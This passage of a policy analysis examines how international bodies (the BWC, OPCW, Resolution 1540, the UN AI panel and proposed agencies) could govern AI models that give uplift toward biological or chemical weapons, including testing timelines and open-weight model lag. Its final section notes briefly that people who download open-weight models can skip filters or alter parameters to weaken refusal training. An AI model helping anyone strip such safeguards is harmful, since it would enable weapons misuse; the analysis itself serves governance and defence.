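Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have objected in recent sessions, but his account of August also shows American reservations on several points. A compromise would therefore have to satisfy at least three governments that agree on little else.

The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its report then goes to the review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, expected agreement but warned that without it the process "risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Some delegates have begun to talk about using instead the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Guthrie thinks scientific advice and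 the investigation of attacks could be organised under it. The protocol would be less suited to work on AI, because it covers only the use of weapons and the danger from AI arises while someone is developing one.

### The American plan to verify the treaty with AI

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how it would work.

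Such a system could plausibly read scientific papers, satellite images, trade records and members' yearly reports in many languages, and pick out places that deserve a closer look. This would ease the problem Revill raised, that there are too many institutions to visit. If AI wrongly flagged 1% of the roughly 17,000 institutions that publish on biology, inspectors working at the OPCW's pace would need about eight and a half months to clear those 170 sites. If it wrongly flagged 10%, they would need about seven years.

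The BWC has no inspectors to send, so an alarm from the system would lead only to an argument between governments. The system would work best on institutions that publish their research, which a secret military laboratory may not do. It would also lack a reliable baseline, because the BWC's yearly reports are incomplete and nobody checks them. The OPCW, by contrast, can search for inconsistencies in declarations that its members must submit.

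Winning trust would be even harder. A government accused on the basis of an American system's findings would want to see the data and reasoning behind them, which the United States might not want to reveal. The OPCW's advisers insist that human experts review what AI finds in chemical declarations, and a false accusation about biological weapons could do at least as much damage as one about chemical weapons. Governments would be more likely to accept a system run by several countries, with evidence that people could check by other means.

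The plan seems to have made little progress. The United States has invited other countries to take part, but no technical design appears to be public, and Guthrie's daily reports on the August 2026 session record no American proposal for it. The draft of October 2025 would let the proposed verification group consider new technologies, so the United States could introduce its idea there. But the American delegation has doubts about the words "legally-binding", and an AI system could be used to enforce the treaty only if members were obliged to answer the questions it raised.

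### Resolution 1540 and people who do not work for a state

The two treaties mainly govern what states do. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 to address non-state actors. It binds all UN members, including the few that have not joined one or both of the treaties. Governments must not support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws against such attempts, including laws against assisting or financing them. They must also control related materials, for example through secure storage, border checks and export controls.

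Resolution 1540's duty to control related materials is its most relevant duty for AI, because export controls apply whether or not a supplier intends harm. The resolution defines these materials to include technology that a treaty or national control list covers and that someone could use to design chemical or biological weapons. A government that put a dangerous model on its control list could therefore argue that it was carrying out the resolution. The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that a government can apply export controls to a model.

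Each government writes its own list, which is a weakness because one country can control a model while another allows a similar one to be downloaded, and both can claim to comply. A Security Council committee collects reports on national laws and helps governments that ask for assistance, but it cannot inspect companies or punish governments.

The Council could close part of this gap with a new resolution that named AI models and set minimum controls on them. The resolution would bind every UN member immediately, whereas countries take years to ratify a treaty. But all five permanent members, including the United States, China and Russia, would have to support it or abstain. Many other states also dislike having the Council make laws for them.

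### Extending the old bodies or founding a new one

| Body | What it does about weapons | What it can do about AI models now |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Inspects declared sites, and others if a member asks | Study them, advise members and talk to suppliers |
| BWC meetings and support unit | Let members consult and exchange reports | Discuss them, and perhaps soon receive regular scientific advice |
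| Resolution 1540 committee | Reviews governments' reports on their laws | Ask governments how they control them |

The case for extending these bodies is that their members have already accepted a ban that covers AI-designed weapons, while a new agreement might have weaker wording or fewer signatories. The OPCW also has laboratories, inspectors and decades of experience in protecting companies' secrets.

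The OPCW can also change without a new treaty. When its members fail to reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation a new task, identifying those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Members could hold a similar vote to have the secretariat study AI models permanently or publish guidelines for the companies that make them.

A vote could not force a developer to hand over a model, however. That would probably require an amendment to the CWC, which any single member can block by voting against it. The OPCW also could not easily take on the larger danger of biological weapons, because viruses and bacteria fall under the BWC. Its mandate does include toxins, and in October 2026 its Executive Council was considering a plan for a network of laboratories to analyse them. The OPCW has held a first joint training event with the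 BWC's support unit, which is a useful beginning, but the unit's four staff in Geneva still lack the capacity to assess new AI models.

The OPCW would also need more technical expertise. Recommendations to it in March 2026 included hiring data scientists and software engineers. An organisation that still needs such staff could not soon judge whether a company had tested its latest model properly. A new body could recruit them from the start, and a small one could keep test questions secret more easily. But it would begin without the treaties' authority, and it would need weapons specialists to tell it which model abilities are dangerous.

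Dividing the work between the treaties and AI governance bodies makes more sense than relying on either alone. The treaties can settle what counts as a weapon and supply experts who know how weapons programmes work, while Resolution 1540 gives governments a legal basis for controlling dangerous technology. None of the three has the access to developers needed to test models before release. If the BWC's members adopt their report in December and the review conference approves it, one inexpensive step would be to set up a temporary group on AI and biology, like the OPCW's group on AI and chemistry. It could advise whoever tests the models, even if governments never agree on biological inspections.

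## International AI bodies that exist and those proposed

No international body has the authority to test AI models for dangerous biological or chemical abilities, or to delay their release. So the fourth condition, that some body has both the mandate and the members, is not met. The UN has two new institutions open to every country, but neither has power over developers. Most proposals for a stronger body would need the consent of the United States, which opposes a global regulator.

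### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global forum where governments discuss AI. Three earlier AI summits, in Britain, South Korea and France, had produced only non-binding pledges, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*.

The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, lead it. The other members include two from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. The panel assesses evidence and publishes reports but cannot set or enforce rules, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026).

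In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) listed chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". This is a fair summary of the evidence from the trials. Broad agreement on it from a panel with American, Chinese and Russian members is useful, but the finding does not help a government decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

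The resolution that created the panel limits both the panel and the forum to non-military matters, and the panel interprets this as excluding military chemical and biological risks. It can therefore examine how AI might help terrorists and lone attackers, but not how it might help state weapons programmes, even though the same model could help all of them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said of the division between civilian and military AI that the technology "does not respect that line" (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

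The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel also plans shorter briefs on pressing subjects, such as the environment, child safety, space and financial markets. Its examples don't include weapons, but the list is open and the panel has offered to take on tasks that member states set, so governments could ask for a brief on biological misuse by non-state actors.

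Such a brief might overlap with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also led. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated advisers for that report. The UN panel has the advantage of a General Assembly mandate, which makes its findings harder to dismiss for governments that had no part in the other report.

The forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026. Donmez reports that it drew more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries, and that it will meet next in New York in 2027. Every government has an equal seat. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) lists the announced themes as AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, international cooperation and human oversight. The Dialogue does not appear to have published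 any position on chemical or biological weapons.

### Proposals for a stronger body

Several proposals borrow from fields in which governments already accept outside scrutiny. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, uses civil aviation as one model. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities rather than airlines, and if a country's authority does badly, other countries may restrict its airlines. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has also pointed to aviation as a model.

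Trager and colleagues propose an international body that would certify countries whose AI regulators met a common standard. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. If the standard required biological tests before release, the international body would check that each national regulator had carried them out. It would not need to see the test questions, so governments could keep dangerous or classified material at home. The penalty would be difficult to impose on the United States, because if it failed its audit, other countries would have to give up American AI products that their own companies depend on.

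The best-known alternative is an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two colleagues wrote that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. Such a body could have its own specialists test how much a model would help someone make biological weapons, and hold the model back if it would help too much.

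Most countries accept IAEA inspections as part of a deal in which they renounce nuclear weapons and keep access to peaceful nuclear technology. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises, which include the United States and China, to accept the same inspections. An AI inspectorate with a similar exemption would miss most of the leading developers.

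*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a conditional treaty. Developers whose projects exceeded a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Projects that passed could continue, which makes the treaty easier to accept than a general halt. But the institutes would have to agree on how much biological uplift is unacceptable, and existing schemes all define that differently. China is also outside the present network.

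A simpler idea is to agree on "red lines", things that AI must never do or that nobody may do with it. In September 2025 Ressa presented a call for red lines at the UN, with more than 200 prominent signatories. They asked governments to agree on the limits, and on ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. The call mentioned engineered pandemics among the dangers but left governments to choose the limits. By late November 2026 governments had announced no such agreement. A ban on helping people make biological weapons would be an obvious candidate because hardly anyone would defend the practice. But someone would have to decide when explaining ordinary virology becomes helping with a weapon.

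In May 2026 OpenAI backed a US-led international AI body that would include China. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report. The article includes misuse by non-state actors among the concerns behind the idea, but does not mention chemical or biological weapons or a power to stop the release of an AI model. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led forum that would also include independent technical experts.

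The strength of OpenAI's plan is its membership. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Companies in the two countries make almost all the leading general-purpose models, so an agreement between them would cover most of the industry. Other countries would have to accept rules they had little part in writing.

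Chesterman and Hall (2026) object to Altman's forum for this reason in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. Both served on the UN's earlier advisory body on AI. They propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that a coalition of willing countries could start without waiting for the United States or China. They say members could include Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states. The agency would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments train regulators and provide a trusted place to share warnings, but it would not license every model.

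This could begin soon, and the members could learn to test models together. But at most about 10% of that supercomputing power would be in coalition countries. Members could demand test results before a model was sold in their markets, as the EU already does to some extent, but they could not make an American or Chinese company hand over an unreleased model.

The table shows how differently these bodies would act on the hypothetical chatbot described earlier, which doubled science graduates' success at harmless stand-in tasks. In this example, the developer has not yet released the chatbot.

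| Type of body | Proposed by | Members | What it could do about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Already exists | 40 experts from all regions | Describe the risk to governments |
| Certifier of regulators | Trager and colleagues | Countries that accept audits | Check that the home regulator had tested the chatbot and acted on the result |
| Inspectorate | Altman and colleagues | Countries with the most powerful AI projects | Test it and restrict its release |
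| Conditional treaty | Scholefield and colleagues | Countries that sign | Audit it, and pause the project if the risk was unacceptable |
| Red lines | Ressa and fellow signatories | Ideally all countries | Forbid its release, if governments had drawn the line at a doubling |
| US-led body | OpenAI | Leading AI powers, including China | Share the result and coordinate a response |
| Coalition | Chesterman and Hall | Willing countries | Share the warning and recommend further tests |

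The bodies that could stop a chatbot need the consent of the country where its developer works. Bodies that could start work without that consent could only issue warnings or recommendations, or keep the chatbot out of their members' markets.

### Proposals made for biology in particular

Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that it begin with "narrow" agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation systems that keep pace with the technology and common standards for testing models, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News (2026) adds that he called for international reporting of serious safety incidents and better ways to verify agreements.

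The ban is the proposal most likely to win support, but it would change the least because the BWC already covers such weapons. A binding Security Council resolution could extend the ban to the few countries outside the treaty and prompt governments to mention AI in their criminal laws, but it would not by itself require developers to test their models. The proposed testing standards would do more, although press accounts of the speech don't indicate who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed.

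Common tests would also affect competition. Anthropic can easily afford a laboratory trial like Active Site's, but most university groups cannot. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face distributes open models, told the same session that the greatest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies and everyone else. Both men had a commercial interest in what they recommended. Governments could reduce the effect on competition by paying for tests of academic models and reserving the most expensive trials for models that do alarmingly well on cheaper ones.

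Bengio asked the Council for more than Amodei did, calling for governments to license the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Developers would then need permission before going ahead, and a good result on biological tests could be a legal condition of getting it. An international body could issue licences only if governments gave it authority over their own companies.

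Scientists from China and the West had produced a more detailed plan in April. At the Royal Society in London, the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety brought together Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, among others. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement they signed. It recommends that:

- developers restrict the most dangerous biological abilities and datasets to vetted users until other defences improve;
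- developers of open-weight models filter hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data;
- the leading AI countries build their own capacity to test how much models help both experts and non-experts;
- governments coordinate on mandatory synthesis screening as an immediate priority.

The signatories also want tiered oversight, like laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. National authorities would get early access to the models most likely to provide serious biological uplift, so that developers would not judge the danger alone.

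The statement recommends weaker measures for biology than for cyberattacks. For models with advanced hacking abilities, it calls on governments and developers to set thresholds that trigger testing and delay release, and to put them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Its recommendations on biology include early access but no such compact. The signatories thought cyberattacks were the more immediate threat, which may explain the difference. But developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released, so the argument for delaying release applies at least as strongly to biology.

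In December 2025, 14 organisations, including some from China, the United States, India and Russia, presented governments with the recommendations in INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). INHR, a Geneva-based non-governmental organisation, developed them with a working group that met during that year's Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) meetings and elsewhere. The recommendations cover both general-purpose and biological AI models and focus on harms with global impact.

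Sixteen of the 20 recommendations are for governments to carry out at home, such as requiring safety evaluations, considering when to regulate open models, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The four international ones are to give BWC members scientific advice on AI, explore possible agreements or institutions, name an official contact in each country, and set up regular sharing of information about threats. Even without a treaty, a published list of these contacts would have helped the American developer in the earlier example, who had a warning about a Chinese model but did not know whom to tell.

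Both groups of experts want national authorities to do the testing and international arrangements to connect those authorities. Neither group asks for a world regulator. Such a system could do less than an inspectorate, but it fits better with what governments have said they will accept.

### What governments want

The United States has been the clearest opponent of a global regulator. The day before the Security Council session, President Trump told the General Assembly he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international bodies should focus on sharing best practices to build each country's own capacity, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

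This leaves some room for cooperation. Kratsios's formula could include shared methods for biological tests and perhaps joint tests by national institutes. Trump has also offered to lead international enforcement of the BWC with the help of AI, an announcement Fluegel (2025) calls "unexpected". The administration seems more willing to accept international policing of weapons than of the AI models that might help make them.

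China expresses more support for international rules. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that countries should keep improving regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and give equal importance to development and security. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised wider access to AI. This general support for cooperation does not commit China to letting foreigners test its companies' unreleased models.

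Britain and France want more regulation but did not specify its form at the session. Ed Miliband, the British Foreign Secretary, said that technology companies could not be left to protect the public, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, called for an international framework. The G20 could be useful for seeking agreement because it includes the United States, China, Russia and India as well as the main European economies.

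Many poorer countries worry more about being denied AI than about too little control of it. IT-Online reported that governments were the only group to rank help with building capacity first in their written submissions to the Global Dialogue, while most other groups ranked safety first. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, said in UN News' *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* that developing countries feared falling so far behind that they could never catch up. Somalia's president warned the Security Council in 2025 of "digital colonialism".

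Such countries could see limits on biological AI models as another export control, like those they already dispute in the BWC talks. A protein-design model may help a poor country develop a vaccine for a disease that drug companies in rich countries ignore. The certification scheme could be especially hard on these countries. Algeria's foreign minister told the Council in 2025 that only ten of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary rules on information technology. If certification had required those rules, the other 45 would have failed and faced trade penalties, although hardly any of the models that cause concern come from Africa.

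A fair agreement would therefore have to offer these governments benefits such as training for their testers and access to the safer biological tools. The UN is considering a fund for AI, but in July Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, said it was too early to discuss its size.

### Testing Lewis's conditions for an agreement

Lewis dismissed the calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons, but also set out what one would require. The parties would have to see a shared threat, agree that they needed to deal with it, and keep the number of participants small. These conditions are sensible, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence on each.

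Lewis traces the nuclear agreements of the Cold War to leaders who remembered the Second World War and had been frightened by the Cuban missile crisis. Scientists now feel a similar sense of threat from AI-assisted biology. Chinese and Western researchers signed the London statement, and Chinese and American testers separately could not rule out dangerous abilities in leading models. In a joint statement on biosecurity and AI, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association agreed that nobody should ever create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

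It is less clear that national leaders share this fear. Xi told Trump at the White House on 24 September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. But neither the commitments the two governments published that week nor the accounts of their November summit mentioned biological weapons. The people who meet Lewis's first condition can advise governments but cannot make commitments for them, so the condition is only partly met.

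On the second condition, Lewis wrote on 31 August that China and Russia appeared unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. Within four weeks, China agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Lewis now looks too pessimistic about China's willingness to talk, but he may still be right about limits, since neither arrangement restricts what a developer can release. Russia's position remains unclear. It has a member on the UN panel, and St Petersburg State University endorsed the December recommendations, but neither represents the Russian government, whose delegation has resisted parts of the BWC negotiations.

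Lewis also warns that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. In talks on conventional weapons, he writes, China proposed thresholds that covered American arms but not its own. Under the conditional treaty, a high limit on computing power could similarly restrict many American projects and few Chinese ones, because the United States has about five times China's share of the leading supercomputing power. A threshold based on measured biological uplift would be harder to manipulate in this way, because it would apply to any model that gave the same help, regardless of the size of the computer that trained it.

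China also has a reason to want limits of its own. Pacific Forum argues that China and the United States both have an interest in managing the biological risks of open-source models. An attacker in either country can download an American or Chinese model, and an epidemic would spread across borders. Common interests do not guarantee cooperation, but they make it less likely that one side's gain is the other's loss.

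Lewis's third condition has the most support from recent events. He argues that each additional participant makes agreement harder and that the UN is the wrong place to begin. The Global Dialogue attracted 170 countries but produced no agreed limits on AI, while two governments agreed in principle within a week to set up an incident channel. If each government had an independent 90% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all n governments would accept it would be 0.9ⁿ. This is 81% for two governments, 21% for 15 (the size of the Security Council), and practically zero for all 193 UN members.

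Real governments influence one another and trade concessions, so the problem is smaller than those figures suggest. The figures also apply only if agreement must be unanimous. If two-thirds of the 193 were enough, the same 90% chance would make success almost certain. But a country that loses the vote could still refuse to open its companies' computers to foreign testers, so the consent of the United States and China matters more for testing than the number of votes.

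Lewis would also deny company leaders equal standing with states. Chesterman and Hall disagree with him about the UN but agree on this point, and want companies to join the discussion without controlling it. Companies will still have to supply models and test results.

An agreement between two countries could later expand to include most others. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention to the disarmament committee in Geneva, and nearly every country has since joined the treaty. The United States and China could likewise start by agreeing on a common method for testing how much AI helps people develop biological weapons, and by each naming an official to receive the results. If the method worked, other countries' safety institutes could adopt it, and the UN panel could report the institutes' findings to governments that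 have no institute of their own.

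## Whether an international body can act fast enough

Even if governments agreed on how to test models, their rules might come too late. Sceptics argue that dangerous abilities spread from one AI model to others within months, while treaty bodies take years to decide, often because every member must consent. A rule would therefore be written for outdated models by the time it took effect. This argument is stronger against bodies that make binding rules than against those that test models and pass on warnings.

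### How quickly open-weight models catch up

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. During that lag, the few companies with the best closed models can still filter requests or withdraw the models. Once open-weight models catch up, those companies can no longer control who has the same abilities.

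Other estimates are longer. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the leading models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because people often run them through outside hosting companies whose errors can lower a model's score.

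These figures all describe general ability, but the lag varies by field. For cyberattacks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for the same field in October 2026.

The lag may be shorter in biology, though nobody appears to have measured it. In August 2025 OpenAI compared its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with its best closed model on questions about laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. The open model scored 1.2 percentage points lower, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Similar scores on one set of questions do not prove that the two models would help a novice equally, but they are a reason not to count on having four months.

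An attacker would also need time to use the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time people need to switch models and the time before an attack. A biological weapon would probably take longer to prepare than a cyberattack, so defenders might have more time than the lag between releases. But the attacker could keep a copy of the model for as long as the work took.

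### A timeline for one dangerous model

Suppose a closed model passes a threshold for biological uplift in month 0. An open-weight model might match it around month 4, based on Epoch AI's average lag, or month 8 if CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek is a better guide. The table shows what governments could finish by then.

| Step | Likely time | Done by month 4? | Done by month 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test with prepared questions | Two weeks | Yes | Yes |
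| Expert red-teaming | One month | Yes | Yes |
| Warning to other governments | Days after the test, if a channel exists | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory trial like Active Site's | More than a year, including preparation | No | No |
| Change to the CWC's lists, with no objection | One year | No | No |
| Change to the CWC's lists, with an objection | 20 months | No | No |

A recent case supports the estimate for a joint test. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the parameters as not yet published, so the two institutes evidently had results within 11 days. They tested only the model's hacking ability, which they found significantly weaker than that of the newest leading models. A biology test could be as quick if the institutes had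 the questions ready and access to a version without filters.

Moonshot's two-step release also gave testers a chance to examine the model before the company lost control of it. If they had found something alarming, Moonshot could have kept the parameters private, though it might not have agreed to.

Companies about to release open-weight models of similar ability need the warning most. If they need two months to test and add safeguards, the warning has to reach them by month 2 of the four-month lag between the closed model's release and theirs. The closed model's developer could give them more time by sending the warning before its own release.

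### The talks on autonomous weapons

The best recent evidence that treaty bodies are slow comes from talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have held these talks for about 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate binding rules. Members instead gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

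Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules, but that the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so their opposition was enough to block the rules. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Meyer also chairs the BWC Working Group, which had five working days left to finish its report after its August session.

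The talks show that a few governments can hold up a large majority under a consensus rule, but not that the technical work has to take so long. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, without deciding its legal status. The dispute was mainly over whether to accept limits on weapons that some leading military powers want to develop.

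Hardly any government openly wants biological weapons, so an agreement to keep AI from helping people make them might be easier to reach. But governments want powerful AI models and may resist rules that delay their release.

### How the chemical weapons treaty changed its lists

The CWC is a more encouraging example, because its members can update its technical parts without renegotiating the treaty. Any member can block an ordinary amendment, which also needs a special conference and then ratification by every country that voted for it.

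The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* sets out a simpler procedure for changing the lists of chemicals:

1. The OPCW's Director-General evaluates the proposal within 60 days of receiving it.
2. The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the Council recommends approval and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
4. The change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members, unless they choose another period.

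Members do not have to ratify the change (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019). If a member objects, the proposal goes to the next annual conference, where a two-thirds majority can approve it if consensus fails. One government can therefore delay the change but cannot block it alone.

The Salisbury poisoning of March 2018 led members to use this procedure. On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok agents to the lists (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*). The Council approved the proposal 90 days later, on 14 January 2019. Russia did not block the decision but dissociated itself from it.

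Russia had made its own proposal, which the Council rejected in February, largely because OPCW staff judged that one of its five parts did not meet the criteria. In April Russia objected to the first proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's. Both proposals then went to the annual conference, which adopted the first one and a revised version of Russia's by consensus on 27 November 2019. Kimball reports in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that this was the first change ever made to the treaty's lists.

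The change took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). Kelle dates this to 20 June and Kimball dates the conference's decision to 28 November, but the OPCW's own documents support an earlier date for each.

The process took 600 days, or about 20 months, from the first proposal. Without an objection, the maximum periods would have totaled 90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days, so the dispute added about eight months. In principle, members could finish in little more than the 90-day objection period if the Council acted at once and shortened the final wait, but governments would then have very little time to adapt their national laws.

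The case shows that governments can update a treaty even while they accuse one another of breaking it. But the update came 27 months after the attack, and it did not cover a related nerve agent that someone used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020. That agent combined features of several chemicals that members had just added to the treaty's lists.

Using that poison was still illegal under the general-purpose criterion. A similar arrangement could work for AI. The main agreement would require governments to prevent the release of models that give serious help with biological weapons, and an annex would specify the tests and thresholds. The general duty would apply to a new model immediately, even while the annex was out of date. However, governments could disagree about what counts as "serious" until experts updated the annex.

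### Four ways to decide faster

Putting technical rules in an annex avoids a new round of ratification, but means that governments accept future rules without asking their parliaments each time. Numbers in an annex can also age quickly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the example of the EU's threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models, 10²⁵ calculations during training. The computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in

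6 × log₂(10) ≈ 20 months,

which is as long as the Novichok amendment took. If governments updated the EU's threshold at that pace, leading models could be using ten times more computing power by the time the new number took effect. The EU can adjust its threshold, but the law contains no automatic formula for doing so. A formula would keep up with the size of models, though size is only a rough guide to how much a model helps with biology.

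Governments could also let a committee of experts set the thresholds, who might then update them within weeks. Scientists are better placed than diplomats to judge which tests are out of date, but how much risk to accept is a political choice. Countries with few AI specialists might see the committee as a way for richer countries to make rules for them. One safeguard would be to let member governments overturn the committee's decisions by a large majority, just as the OPCW's Council can block a challenge inspection.

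Governments could act faster if they agreed on responses before any model crossed a threshold. For example, they could promise to delay the release of open-weight models of similar ability by 60 days after a worrying test result. Officials would not need to negotiate during the emergency, but they might have to act on weak evidence. In the earlier hypothetical trial of a chatbot, the confidence interval for the uplift ran from 3.6 to 26.4 percentage points. If governments had set their limit at ten points, they could not be sure that the chatbot exceeded it. Adding a second trial of the same size with the same result would narrow the interval only to about 7 to 23 points, and by then an open-weight model might have caught up.

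Acting on the first trial is easier to defend for open-weight models, because a mistaken release cannot be reversed, whereas a mistaken delay sets the developer and its users back two months. But frequent false alarms would hold back useful research and give governments a reason to abandon the scheme. Ending the delay automatically unless a second test supported it would limit the damage from a wrong result.

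The last option is for a small group of countries to act first, as Britain and the United States did when they tested Kimi K3. This avoids the need to persuade nearly 200 governments. However, other countries may be less willing to accept the findings, especially when two Western institutes judge a Chinese product. The institutes could reduce suspicion by inviting a Chinese laboratory to repeat the test before the model's parameters became public.

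### Which functions can be fast

An international body could assess a model and inform governments within about a month if, before the emergency, it had tests ready, a named contact in each country and access to the model. A laboratory trial would come too late to guide the first decision, but it could show whether to keep or lift a temporary limit.

An international body could change rules quickly only within limits its members had already accepted. A new obligation would probably take at least a year, and much longer if any government could veto it. Shared fear can shorten the process, as Syria's hurried accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 suggests, but a body that depends on fear may act only after an attack.

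Verification would be slow to set up. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to record how much computing they do would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. Inspectors could use simpler methods sooner.

National governments can enforce a decision much faster than an international body can. In June 2026, for example, the United States suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. In an emergency, the body would therefore have to rely on the developer's home government to stop a release. The body would have the best chance of acting in time if that government had already agreed which test result would require it to intervene.

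## Which AI tools and suppliers an agreement would miss

An agreement that governments enforce on their largest AI developers would cover only those companies' models. Sceptics object that it would miss much of what matters: models that anyone can download, specialised biological tools, developers in countries that did not sign, and states' own weapons programmes. This objection is largely right about AI oversight, but it is weaker against controls on materials, because an attacker needs physical ingredients no matter which model gave the advice.

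### Open-weight models

A developer can enforce safeguards only on a model it runs itself. The filters on a hosted chatbot are separate programs, and someone who downloads the model does not have to run them. They can also alter the model's parameters, which determine whether it refuses dangerous requests. Özcan and colleagues report that such changes cost little, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it. Licences are hard to enforce too. Meta's licence forbade military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

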